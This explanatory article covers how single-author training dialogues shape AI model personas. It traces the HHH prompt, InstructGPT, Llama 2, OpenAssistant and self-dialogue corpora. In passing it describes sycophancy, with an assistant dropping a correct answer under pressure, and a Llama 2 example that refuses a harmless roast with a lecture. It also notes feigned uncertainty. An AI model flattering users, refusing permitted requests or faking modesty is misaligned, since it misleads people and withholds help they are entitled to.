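# Training Dialogues in Which One Person Writes Both User and Assistant, and the Assistant Character That Results

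## How example conversations turn a text predictor into an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that predict what text is likely to come next. After its first round of training, a model can continue almost any document but does not consistently answer questions. To teach it to do so, developers usually start by training it on example conversations between a user and an assistant. In many early and influential collections of these, one paid writer wrote both sides of each conversation. Dialogue researchers call the result a self-dialogue; a plainer name is single-author dialogue. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it reported that its trainers had played both parts.

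The person who writes the assistant's replies also decides what sort of user is asking, how clearly they ask, and whether they ever object. How much those choices affect the finished assistant depends on how training works.

### Base models and transcripts

The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses a large collection of web pages, code and other documents. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a 314-billion-parameter model, describes pretraining on about 12.5 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The result is called a base model.

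A base model does not reliably answer a question. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook The RLHF Book, gives the example that after "What is the capital of France?" a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The first question is likely to appear in a list of quiz questions, where another question would come next.

The traditional way to get a helpful answer from a base model, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is to write the request as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", stop just after the Assistant's name, and let the model continue. One early version put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the request. The model's parameters don't change and it is still only predicting text, but a helpful answer is now the probable continuation. The method is fragile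 because, as *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) notes, a base model has no special token for the end of its turn. It hasn't been trained to stop before the user's next message, and may well write that too.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this mathematically. They treat human conversation, which a base model learns to approximate, as a mixture over possible speakers:

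$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\; p(z \mid c)\; dz$$

Here $u$ is the next utterance, $c$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is the speaker's hidden state, including their beliefs, mood and goals. The formula describes drawing a plausible speaker given the conversation, then drawing something that speaker would say. Many speakers are plausible after a short conversation, so the possible continuations stay varied. Training the model as an assistant narrows the mixture of speakers towards one consistent voice, whatever the context.

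The formula describes an ideal base model. Recent base models depart from it in at least one way, because some developers now mix instruction-like data into pretraining. *Motif 3* lists such a dataset among its sources. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* found that, without a helper program to format the task, six of eight base models scored zero on a test of tool calling, while two Qwen3.5 base models already produced usable calls.

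### The chat template

A name at the start of a line doesn't mark the speaker reliably enough for a deployed assistant, so software converts every conversation into a fixed format, called the chat template, before the model reads it. The template puts a special token and the name of a role at the start of each message, and another special token at the end. The usual roles are user, assistant and system, with system messages holding background instructions from the developer. To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model writes the message. Generation stops when the model produces the closing marker.

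Developers use different markers, but the model always receives one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for the person typing. The "user" is whatever text stands between two markers, so a message that a contractor invented has the same form as one from a member of the public.

### The usual order of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step after pretraining. The model learns to reproduce the assistant's replies in example conversations that follow the chat template. A small exercise in The RLHF Book trains a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a dataset written by people. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers and stops.

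Preference training comes next in the standard recipe. It trains the model to produce replies that a judge rates higher, rather than to copy a given reply. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had trainers rank several alternative replies, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the assistant's predicted score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs less computation, trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate scoring model. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an openly documented model, describes typical checks that compare mathematical answers with known solutions and run code against test cases, giving credit only if the code passes every test.

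The order varies more than introductory accounts suggest. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes another open model trained in the sequence just given. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of several model families. Among them, Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who work mainly on tasks with checkable answers often skip preference training.

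Training an assistant still usually starts with SFT because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. *What Broke & Why* describes training a model to issue search queries. Every attempt failed the format check, so the reward never changed. A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples got some attempts to pass. The Olmo 3 branch shows that developers can skip SFT for some tasks, but for a general conversational assistant, SFT usually sets the basic form of a reply, and later stages adjust the resulting model.

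### What the training objective counts

SFT uses the same basic loss as pretraining, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The difference lies in which tokens count. For a conversation of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$, and $m_t$ for a mask that is 1 on the assistant's tokens and 0 on the user's. The loss is thus an average over the assistant's tokens alone. Practitioners call the use of such a mask loss masking.

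In a two-turn exchange, the user writes "Capital of Peru?" and the assistant replies "Lima." The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural. The table omits each turn's opening role marker, which has a mask of 0.

| Token | Half | Probability | Negative log | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | user | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| of | user | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Peru | user | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
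| ? | user | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Lima | assistant | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| . | assistant | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 |
| closing marker | assistant | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 |

The losses on the three counted tokens add up to 2.30, an average of about 0.77. More than half of the total comes from the closing marker, so this example mostly trains the model to stop. If training raised all three probabilities to 0.9, the average loss would fall to about 0.11. Without the mask, the losses on all seven tokens would add up to 12.43, with four fifths coming from the user's question, so much of the training signal would go into predicting what people ask.

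The mask leaves the user's words visible to the model. The 0.50 for "Lima" is a probability given "Capital of Peru?", and training changes how the model gets from that question to that answer. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) states the general rule in its objective, where the model conditions on user messages but is not trained to predict them. An unrealistic user in the training data can therefore still matter, because the model learns which replies go with which kinds of message.

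Developers differ in which messages they count toward the loss and how they weight them, which affects whose writing the model learns from. In longer conversations, some count every assistant message and others only the last one. The formula above, which *STaR-DRO* (2026) uses, averages within each example, so a long reply weighs no more than a short one. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* sums the loss over each example before averaging across examples, so demonstrations with more counted tokens get more weight, and a long-winded writer has more influence per conversation than a terse one. Masking is not universal either. In Hugging Face's training tool, documented in *SFT Trainer*, developers have to switch on assistant-only loss for conversational data. With the setting off, training on single-author dialogues also teaches the model to produce the user messages that the writer imagined.

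Reversing the mask, so that a model trains on the user's turns instead of the assistant's, produces a user simulator, a model that plays the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained base models this way on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, where lower means better prediction. On messages from users it had not seen, their eight-billion-parameter simulator scored 5.6, while an assistant model of the same size scored 26.2. Starting from a base model also worked better than starting from an assistant, and they concluded that base models are neutral and that developers can train them towards either role.

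One of their results doesn't fit easily with the mixture picture. The untrained base model scored 98.3 on the same messages, far worse than the assistant, but Kang and colleagues report that base models predict human speakers better than assistants do. The two teams used different models and prompts, which may explain the disagreement.

### Persona, user model and sycophancy

A persona is the stable set of traits, manner and values that a model shows when it speaks as the assistant. For example, an assistant might respond to a tax question and a request for a limerick with the same brisk good humour, and admit uncertainty in both. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the software that produces it, much as one would distinguish a character in a novel from the author. The persona is a default that the model can leave. *The Assistant Axis* finds that models can represent many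 personas but typically return to a helpful Assistant identity that developers cultivate after pretraining.

A user model is what the assistant implicitly assumes or infers about the person it is talking to. (A model that plays the user is called a user simulator.) In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal state to change the user's inferred income from middle to low, and its travel recommendations shifted towards cheaper options. Such an inference can affect the reply even when it is wrong about the actual person. The researchers also found that changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same.

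Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose the assistant has correctly named Lima as Peru's capital, the user answers "I'm fairly sure it's Cusco", and the assistant apologises and switches to Cusco. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classes this as stance instability under pressure, in which the assistant reverses its position without new information or argument.

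Definitions of sycophancy differ in breadth, which affects what a study can count. The popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, covers replies that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a wider definition that requires a cue from the user, a reply that moves towards the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgement or needed correction. Praising a business plan without mentioning its obvious flaw would count, even if every sentence of the praise were true, but warmth or honest agreement would not. The wider definition seems closer to what people dislike about flattery, but a test with known right answers will miss much of what it covers.

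### Who wrote which half

Training conversations come mainly from paid writers, members of the public using a deployed assistant, and models. The simplest way to tell these sources apart is by who wrote the user's half and who wrote the assistant's, because the two halves often have different authors. Paid writers have two rows in the table because they can work alone or in pairs.

| Kind of dialogue | User's half | Assistant's half |
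|---|---|---|
| Single-author dialogue | a paid writer | the same writer |
| Two-person dialogue | one person | a second person, responding to the first |
| Real user log | a member of the public | usually a deployed model |
| Synthetic dialogue | mostly or wholly a model | a model |

WildChat, the collection that Naous and colleagues used, is a log of nearly half a million English conversations between ChatGPT and real users from 192 countries. With ordinary masking, a new model trained on WildChat learns to reproduce only ChatGPT's replies. It therefore learns to imitate an assistant whose own early training included dialogues in which one person wrote both sides.

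Actual datasets can span more than one row of the table. OpenAI gave its trainers model-written suggestions while they composed replies, so even those dialogues were not purely human work. The SFT data for OLMo 2 combined existing instruction datasets with synthetic material. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one SFT stage for Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million reasoning examples with answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and that the conversational branch then trained on about 2.2 million more examples from sources that included three versions of GPT. According to the RLHF Book, human-written sets of around 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release.

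## How the dialogues are written, and by whom

The early Anthropic assistant was given fourteen sample conversations before each request, only about 4,600 words in all. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) report in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that two of them wrote the conversations in an ad hoc way, before the team had built any tests of the result. The two researchers invented both the person asking for help and the assistant. The paper doesn't say how they divided the work, so each conversation may have one author or two.

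### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

The GitHub user jareddk posted the full text of the prompt in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models* (HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless). It opens by describing an AI that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". The conversations that follow show this character dealing with ordinary problems, such as whether to salt the water for spaghetti, how to flatten a nested Python dictionary, and what to do about a friend's unruly child.

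In one dialogue, a company has written to a job applicant asking "to chat" by phone, and the applicant wonders whether this means an offer. The assistant guesses that the informal word is a good sign, since a company would probably send a rejection in writing. The applicant asks, "I'm quite worried though, are you sure it isn't bad news?" The assistant answers, "I really don't know, and I don't want to get your hopes up." It adds that the employer may have some contingencies to discuss. The character is warm and willing to guess, but it doesn't reassure the anxious applicant more than the evidence justifies.

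The assistant's modesty is partly a performance. When a user asks about Bangladesh's general election of June 1996, the assistant says its memory is "a bit hazy" and recommends Google or Wikipedia. The user has no internet access, so the assistant tries anyway and gives the winning party's exact result, 146 of 300 seats. The writer presumably knew or looked up the answer and added the hesitation to suit the character. Askell and colleagues, who wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, worried more generally that prompting would produce only "an honest-seeming facade" in imitation of its examples.

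The character also leaves some errors uncorrected. An angry parent, whose daughter has been criticising Thomas Jefferson, claims that Jefferson wrote most of the Constitution. Jefferson was a diplomat in Paris when the convention drafted it. The assistant suggests that the daughter was perhaps just being rebellious, and later confirms that Jefferson kept slaves, but it never corrects the claim about the Constitution. Whether the writers missed the error or thought a correction would be tactless, a model trained on the conversation gets the same example.

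None of the fourteen dialogues shows the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous. In the closest example, a user demands to know whether women should be housewives, and the assistant declines to give a "right answer" to a moral question. Even so, Askell and colleagues observed that models reading the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour, which they attributed to the "personality" the prompt conveyed. The prompt also improved the models' choices between better and worse replies on about two hundred test comparisons the team wrote, including those about harm, and the largest models did best. This is early evidence that a few pages of invented dialogue can suggest a character who behaves predictably in situations the writers never described.

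A prompt of 4,600 words takes up room and computation every time the model replies, so the team also trained the behaviour into the model, using a method they called context distillation. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the fourteen conversations and $X$ is other text from a large collection. The original model $p_0$ predicts $X$ with the conversations in its context, and the new model $p_\theta$ predicts $X$ without them. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's predictions are from the original model's, and is zero when they match. Training therefore teaches the new model to act as if it had just read the conversations.

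Ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations would have a different effect, which Askell and colleagues showed with a list of numbers. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list doesn't start with 64, though it picks up the counting pattern quickly if the list continues. Contractors preferred the model with the conversations in its prompt to the distilled model about 53% of the time, so distillation preserved most of the effect.

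### Recruiting and instructing the writers

SFT on demonstrations needs thousands of examples, which means hiring people to write them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the model whose methods it reused for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

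OpenAI's researchers screened candidates with a four-part test. They measured how often a candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive, and about how to rank model outputs. They also scored the candidate's replies to a few delicate prompts on a seven-point scale, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. To pass, a candidate needed roughly 75% agreement and a score of six out of seven on the replies. Only one part of the test involved writing, and the test as a whole emphasised recognising offence and harm. It selected people who shared the researchers' sense of what was sensitive. This is a reasonable way to get consistent work, but it narrows the range of people who write the assistant.

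Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%. With so few respondents, these percentages describe the whole team only roughly.

The labellers received written instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The instructions changed during the project, and one change matters for the assistant's character. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

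OpenAI's published excerpts, which come from the evaluation instructions, define a helpful output as one that is clear, answers the question the person meant to ask, and doesn't ramble. In borderline cases, labellers had to choose the output they would rather receive from a "customer assistant" helping them with the task. This casts the assistant character as a customer service worker, with the manners people expect of one.

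Volunteers on the OpenAssistant project worked from much more explicit guidelines, which *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reproduces in full. Anyone writing as the assistant had to be friendly, and polite even to a rude user. On matters of opinion, they had to present at least two common viewpoints without endorsing any. If the user insisted on a personal view, the writer had to explain that the assistant has none by default, whatever the writer's own opinions were. Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on these dialogues were highly consistent with the guidelines, but give no figure.

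The guidelines also covered the user's messages. Volunteers had to ask about real-life needs, vary their phrasing and politeness, and avoid spelling mistakes, grammatical errors and prompts without a clear request. Those rules produce clean data, but the user in it always knows what they want and types it correctly.

### Inventing the request

OpenAI needed invented requests because its customers rarely gave the older GPT-3 model direct instructions. Most had learned to write the beginning of a document and let the model continue it. To train the first InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers for three kinds of prompt:

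- For a plain prompt, the labeller made up any task, with the sole condition that the tasks as a whole be varied.
- For a few-shot prompt, the labeller wrote an instruction together with several queries and their responses. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with some tweets as queries and "Positive" or "Negative" as responses.
- For a user-based prompt, the labeller wrote a request to fit a use that somebody had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

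The few-shot prompts are the only kind clearly described as having one person write both the query and the response. Labellers also wrote the replies to the other two kinds, but Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether the same person wrote both the request and the reply. For the user-based prompts, a separate labeller first reduced customers' applications to vague task descriptions to protect the applicants' privacy. Labellers then wrote prompts to fit those descriptions, guessing what such a customer might type.

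Labellers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set, or 89%. This overstates how much they wrote, because OpenAI got several training examples out of each few-shot prompt. From a prompt with $K$ pairs of queries and responses, it could make $K$ examples, each training on one pair with the other $K-1$ as context. This probably also explains why the demonstrations are so short, with a median reply of 18 tokens to a labeller's prompt and 39 to a customer's.

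After customers got access to the first InstructGPT model in early 2021, they supplied most of the new prompts. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the scoring model and all of those used in reinforcement learning. Invented users were therefore the source of most prompts only in the first stage of training.

A labeller who writes both the request and the answer already knows what the request means. Labellers who answered customers' requests had to infer what the customer wanted and skip any request that was too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers may sometimes have guessed wrong.

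*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, includes an example in which one annotator wrote both a request and its refusal. The user asks for a "particularly brutal" roast with swearing. The assistant refuses, saying that vulgar language and deliberately hurting people's feelings are never acceptable, and recommends constructive feedback instead. Meta classed this as a safety example, so the annotator probably wrote the request in order to have something to refuse. A real person asking for a roast would more likely want a joke and might well object to the lecture, but the example ends with the refusal.

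### Composing the reply

The writer of a reply has to imagine how a helpful machine would answer. For ChatGPT, OpenAI gave trainers model-written suggestions, which they could presumably use unchanged, edit, or ignore. Training treats any suggested words they kept exactly like words they wrote themselves. To that extent, the new model was learning from an older model's output that a person had approved. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the suggested text trainers kept, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the replies people wrote themselves.

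Dialogues in which one person wrote both sides were only part of ChatGPT's supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI mixed them with the InstructGPT examples, which it converted into dialogue format. Some of the users in ChatGPT's first training set were therefore real customers, though they had sent their requests through a developers' interface rather than a chat window.

OpenAI also pointed out that the ideal answer in any demonstration depends on what the model knows, but the writer can only go by what the writer knows. Suppose a trainer remembers the year of a minor treaty and states it without hesitation. If the model never learned the year in pretraining, the example teaches it to name a year confidently anyway. The Bangladesh conversation has the opposite fault, since a model that knew the result would learn from it to sound unsure.

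Writers may imitate models even when no suggestions appear on the screen. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) describe a publicly funded project to build Polish language models, for which hired annotators wrote much of the training data. The researchers note the paradox that human authors now have to learn the style of model replies, which has become a recognisable variety of language. The first trainers had to imagine how an assistant would talk because they had no existing one to copy.

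OpenAssistant's organisers forbade volunteers to paste in text from ChatGPT, banned those who did, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Volunteers could also write similar phrases themselves, because the project's guidelines required them to warn users, on medical or legal questions, that the assistant was a language model and could be wrong. Kilcher and colleagues accept that some of ChatGPT's text probably got through.

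### Checking the work

Review can change what a company collects next. Meta began with millions of examples from other people's datasets, then replaced them with a much smaller number from its own vendors, and the model improved notably. *Llama 2* also reports that data from different vendors' annotators led to markedly different models, which suggests that instructions and recruitment matter even when the task is nominally the same. The researchers then compared 180 human-written examples with samples from the trained model and were surprised to find that the model's replies were often about as good. They stopped at 27,540 examples and moved their annotators to preference data.

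In *Llama 2*'s preference stage, annotators still wrote the user's message, but they chose between two replies from different versions of the model instead of writing one themselves. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons.

Anthropic used a similar arrangement, and its instructions to contractors are in the file that jareddk posted. Contractors had to chat with the AI about any task they liked, treat it "like a friend or an expert", and pick the more helpful and honest of two responses. They could point out the AI's mistakes in their next message. The suggested tasks ranged from fixing a bug to comforting a parent whose daughter had left for college. These contractors still made up their problems, but they didn't write the AI's replies.

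Reviewers also disagree with one another. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time when choosing between model outputs. To handle disagreement, OpenAssistant had several volunteers rank the same replies and merged their rankings with a method from voting theory. This produces a consensus on which reply is best, but someone still had to write each reply.

### Who wrote both halves

Companies describe their data as "human-written" without saying whether the same person wrote both the user and assistant turns, so it is often hard to tell whether a dataset consists of single-author dialogues. The table summarizes the information available for the best-known early datasets.

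| Examples | Authors of the two halves |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourteen conversations | two researchers, in an unknown division of labour |
| InstructGPT, few-shot prompts | one labeller |
| InstructGPT, other invented prompts | labellers, possibly different ones |
| InstructGPT, customer prompts | a customer, then a labeller |
| ChatGPT's new dialogues | one trainer, with a model's suggestions |
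| Llama 2 demonstrations | one annotator |
| Dolly | one employee, or sometimes two |
| No Robots | paid writers, possibly different ones |
| OpenAssistant | normally a different volunteer for each message |

Dolly is a set of about 15,000 examples that employees of the software company Databricks wrote in 2023. According to its dataset card, Databricks asked them to write prompt-response pairs, but partway through also let them answer one another's questions. The card for No Robots credits skilled annotators with both the instructions and the demonstrations, but doesn't specify whether the same annotator wrote both parts of an example.

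Most of these examples are also very short. Each Llama 2 demonstration and Dolly example has one request and one answer, so the writer never has to decide how the user would react. ChatGPT's trainers had to decide this because they wrote conversations with more than one exchange.

OpenAssistant instead had more than 13,500 volunteers build conversations one message at a time. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and a lottery determined which prompts would continue. Other volunteers then read the conversation so far and wrote the next message, sometimes as the assistant and sometimes as the user. Because several people could answer the same message, each conversation grew into a tree, and any path from the opening prompt along the branches reads as a complete dialogue. The released collection has 161,443 messages, about 5% of them synthetic, and 10,968 completed trees.

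An OpenAssistant volunteer who continued the user's side was reacting to someone else's answer, and could ask for clarification or change the direction of the conversation. But that volunteer usually hadn't asked the original question either. The "user" in a long thread may be two or three people, none of whom needed the answer. OpenAssistant therefore avoids having one writer who knows both sides in advance, but its dialogues still lack a user who wants something throughout. A small group of heavy contributors also wrote a significant share of the messages, so the headline number of contributors overstates how widely the writing was shared.

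### Recent practice

The large companies now disclose less about their writers than OpenAI did in 2022. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, last updated in April 2025, lists human trainers, along with users and researchers, as a source of training information. It omits how many trainers there are, what guidelines they follow, and whether they still write both sides of the dialogues. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclose little more. Pęzik and colleagues reviewed a number of these models and found that the vast majority were released without their instruction data and with very little documentation of it.

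The PLLuM project is an exception. Of the 77,574 examples in its training set, people wrote 49%, most of the rest were converted automatically from existing language datasets, and only 7% are synthetic. Some of the human-written examples have one author and others have several. The collection includes more than 3,500 longer dialogues, averaging about twelve turns. Once the team had an early model, annotators produced some of the dialogues by talking to it and correcting its replies, so the assistant's half contains both the model's writing and the annotator's.

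Early versions of the project's model mixed up the Polish and English rules for punctuation and capital letters in emails. Fewer than a hundred well-written emails in SFT were enough to teach it the Polish conventions. Preference training later brought back some of the English habits, because annotators were choosing among replies from models that had learned mostly from English.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe building an AI companion, a chatbot meant for friendly and emotionally sensitive talk. They thought synthetic dialogues alone would miss too much of how people speak, so they paired annotators and had each pair talk over four or five days, with a few optional topics to start them off. This was meant to produce conversations that ran from first introductions to some familiarity. Training then treats one partner's lines as the assistant's. The team combined these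 conversations with synthetic dialogues, in which one model played the companion, another played the user, and a third decided every five turns whether to change the subject.

Editors then revised both kinds of dialogue by hand. In the synthetic dialogues they rewrote phrases that sounded robotic. In the human ones they corrected typing errors, took out verbal tics, and sometimes reordered the turns to make the conversation more logical. This editing removed some of the irregularities of real talk that pairing the annotators had produced.

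## What a conversation loses when one person writes it

The Echo-N1 team paired its annotators to get conversations between people who were getting to know each other. Years earlier, researchers building voice assistants and chatbots had tried both pairs and single writers, and several teams had settled on single writers, partly because of cost. Some also liked that having one person write both speakers avoided misunderstandings between them.

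### Edinburgh's self-dialogues

In 2017, a University of Edinburgh team entered the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that can talk about any subject. *Edina* (Krause, Damonte and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team first paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Collection was slow because both workers had to be online at once, so the team asked one worker to write both speakers, with little instruction beyond a topic such as Disney films or American football. The 2,717 workers wrote 24,283 conversations, about 3.65 million words, for just under $18,000.

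Fainberg, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Talking to myself*, compared these self-dialogues with 618 conversations between paired workers. The median self-dialogue took 6.5 minutes to write, while the median worker in a pair needed 14.9 minutes, much of it spent waiting for the other person. Many gave up, and only 50.8% of the paired assignments were completed. When one partner left, the other could still get paid by imagining the rest of the conversation. One Steelers fan whose partner had left filled the remaining boxes with lines such as "they are skilled", "and play well" and "im confident".

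About 32% of the 618 conversations were incomplete, and another 35% had an ending that one person made up. That leaves about 200 with two people from start to finish, a small sample to compare with 24,283.

The time difference also depends partly on length. A pair had to write 30 messages, while a self-dialogue had 20, or ten on narrower topics. The pairs took about 30 seconds per message. At 6.5 minutes each, self-dialogues took about 20 seconds per message with 20 messages and 39 with ten. The saving in money is clearer, because each paired conversation requires paying two people. Krause and colleagues put the saving at half.

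They also preferred the content of the self-dialogues. They argued that both speakers in a self-dialogue are "equally expert", so the conversation can go into detail, whereas pairs often misunderstood each other and took several turns to sort it out. They called this "undesirable complexity", and it probably was for their chatbot, which often answered by finding a similar line in the stored conversations and returning the reply that followed. But these turns are some of the most useful in the data for an assistant that has to find out what a stranger wants.

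One of the paired conversations shows what the team wanted to avoid. A Green Bay Packers fan boasts that the Packers have the most championships, and a Steelers fan replies that the Steelers have six and nobody else does. The Steelers fan asks whether the Packers fan means division championships, then mistakes the Packers' 13 titles for 13 appearances. After about ten messages, they work out that the Packers fan is counting titles won before the Super Bowl existed. A single author could have written this exchange only by knowing about the early titles and convincingly pretending not to.

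Fainberg and colleagues judged the self-dialogues better overall on "closer inspection", but they report no ratings, criteria or count of clarifications. They also complain of both misunderstanding and boredom in the pairs, and the boredom may have more to do with paying strangers to chat than with having two authors. The paired conversation they label "very good" is even evidence against the argument for equal expertise, because the speakers have something to tell each other when they know different things. One hasn't heard of the new *Baywatch* film and the other hasn't seen *Logan*. When one half-remembers a television series about a town trapped under a dome, the other knows which network showed it and who wrote the book.

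In *Towards Exploiting Background Knowledge for Building Conversation Systems*, Moghe, Arora and colleagues (2018) also tried to pair workers before turning to self-dialogues. They wanted Mechanical Turk workers to chat about films, but most logged in, found nobody there and left within seconds. The team then had one worker write both sides of each chat, and asked 15 evaluators, who didn't know how the chats had been made, to rate 500 of them. The chats averaged 4.47 out of 5 for resembling a natural two-person chat. The evaluators had no real two-person chats for comparison, so the score shows that self-dialogues read well, but not that readers couldn't tell the difference. Readers may also not notice that neither speaker ever gets confused.

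### Booking tickets with Google

Google's *Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2019) presents 7,708 self-dialogues and 5,507 two-person dialogues about the same tasks: ordering pizza or coffee and booking cinema tickets, restaurant tables, rides and car repairs.

Google collected the two-person dialogues with a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which a person believes they are talking to a machine but a hidden human operator supplies its replies. Crowd workers spoke to the "assistant" through a microphone, while trained agents typed the answers and software read them aloud. The method lets people speak as they would to a machine that understood them well. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015) note in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that it is slow and expensive. Google's self-dialogues cost about a sixth as much per conversation and needed no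 agents or transcribers.

Byrne and colleagues sometimes saw misunderstandings lead to frustration between two people, but never in the self-dialogues, which they attributed to the same person writing both sides. They also found that self-dialogues can't reproduce the hesitations and more complicated errors of the spoken conversations. In one spoken booking, the user asks for the "Regal Neshaminy", changes it to the AMC Neshaminy, and then has to spell the name because the agent didn't catch it. Someone typing both sides would have little reason to invent this exchange. But two people typing to each other wouldn't need the spelling either, so part of what the self-dialogues lack comes from writing rather than from having one author.

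The instructions show the difference in knowledge more directly. For a cinema booking between two people, the person speaking as the user chose a film and a city, and the agent had a checklist of details to find out. A self-dialogue writer first looked up the cinema, showtimes and prices online, then had to make the assistant ask about all of them, already knowing the answers.

Byrne and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on 5,000 dialogues from each collection.

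| | Self-dialogues | Two-person dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| User's half | typed by a crowd worker | spoken by a crowd worker, then transcribed |
| Assistant's half | typed by the same worker | typed by a trained agent |
| Different words used | 17,275 | 13,490 |
| Perplexity | 16.28 | 6.44 |
| BLEU | 4.73 | 15.16 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 16.28 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 6%, compared with 16% for the two-person dialogues. BLEU, which measures how much of the wording in a model's reply matches the real one, was also better for the two-person dialogues.

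Byrne and colleagues concluded that the self-dialogues were more diverse and took less conventional paths, which is surprising if one expects invented conversation to be more formulaic than real conversation. They may be right, but the two collections differed in more than the number of authors. Half of every two-person dialogue came from agents who worked from checklists and did the same few tasks for hours a day. Serban and colleagues had already described the likely effect with an imaginary bus-information service, where an operator who reads from a script is easier to model than one who improvises. The self-dialogue writers were told to keep their conversations "new and fresh" and not to repeat earlier ones. Speech and writing also differ in vocabulary and formality. The perplexity gap therefore shows that Google's two-person dialogues were more predictable, but it can't show that having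 two authors made them so, or which collection is closer to how people would use an assistant.

### Trouble written to order

One person writing both sides of a conversation can invent difficulties, especially when asked to. Google told some Taskmaster-1 writers to describe an unsuccessful attempt to buy cinema tickets. In one of the resulting dialogues, the user wants to see *Shazam!* at four or six o'clock, but both showings have sold out. The user asks about *Captain Marvel* instead. The assistant offers three showtimes, the user picks 7:10, and the assistant says that showing has sold out too. The user says "Wow, that's too bad", turns down an offer to check another cinema, and thanks the assistant for its help.

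Although the booking fails, each speaker understands every message the first time, and the user isn't annoyed at having been offered a sold-out showing. The writer followed the instructions, which were about ticket availability. It's fairly easy to invent an external obstacle like a lack of seats, but harder to invent a user whose message the assistant reasonably misunderstands.

*TicketTalk* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2020) describes a later, larger Google collection about cinema tickets, made up entirely of self-dialogues. Its 23,789 conversations were written from more than three dozen sets of instructions. Some called for errors or a change of mind, and others gave the writer a half-finished conversation to continue, so that the team could fill gaps where its model did badly. Raters found that replies from a model trained on 10,000 of these dialogues made sense 86.5% of the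 time, almost as often as human-written replies. This is good evidence that directed self-dialogues can train a competent booking agent. But the raters judged single replies to existing conversations, so the test didn't show what happened when the model misread a live customer.

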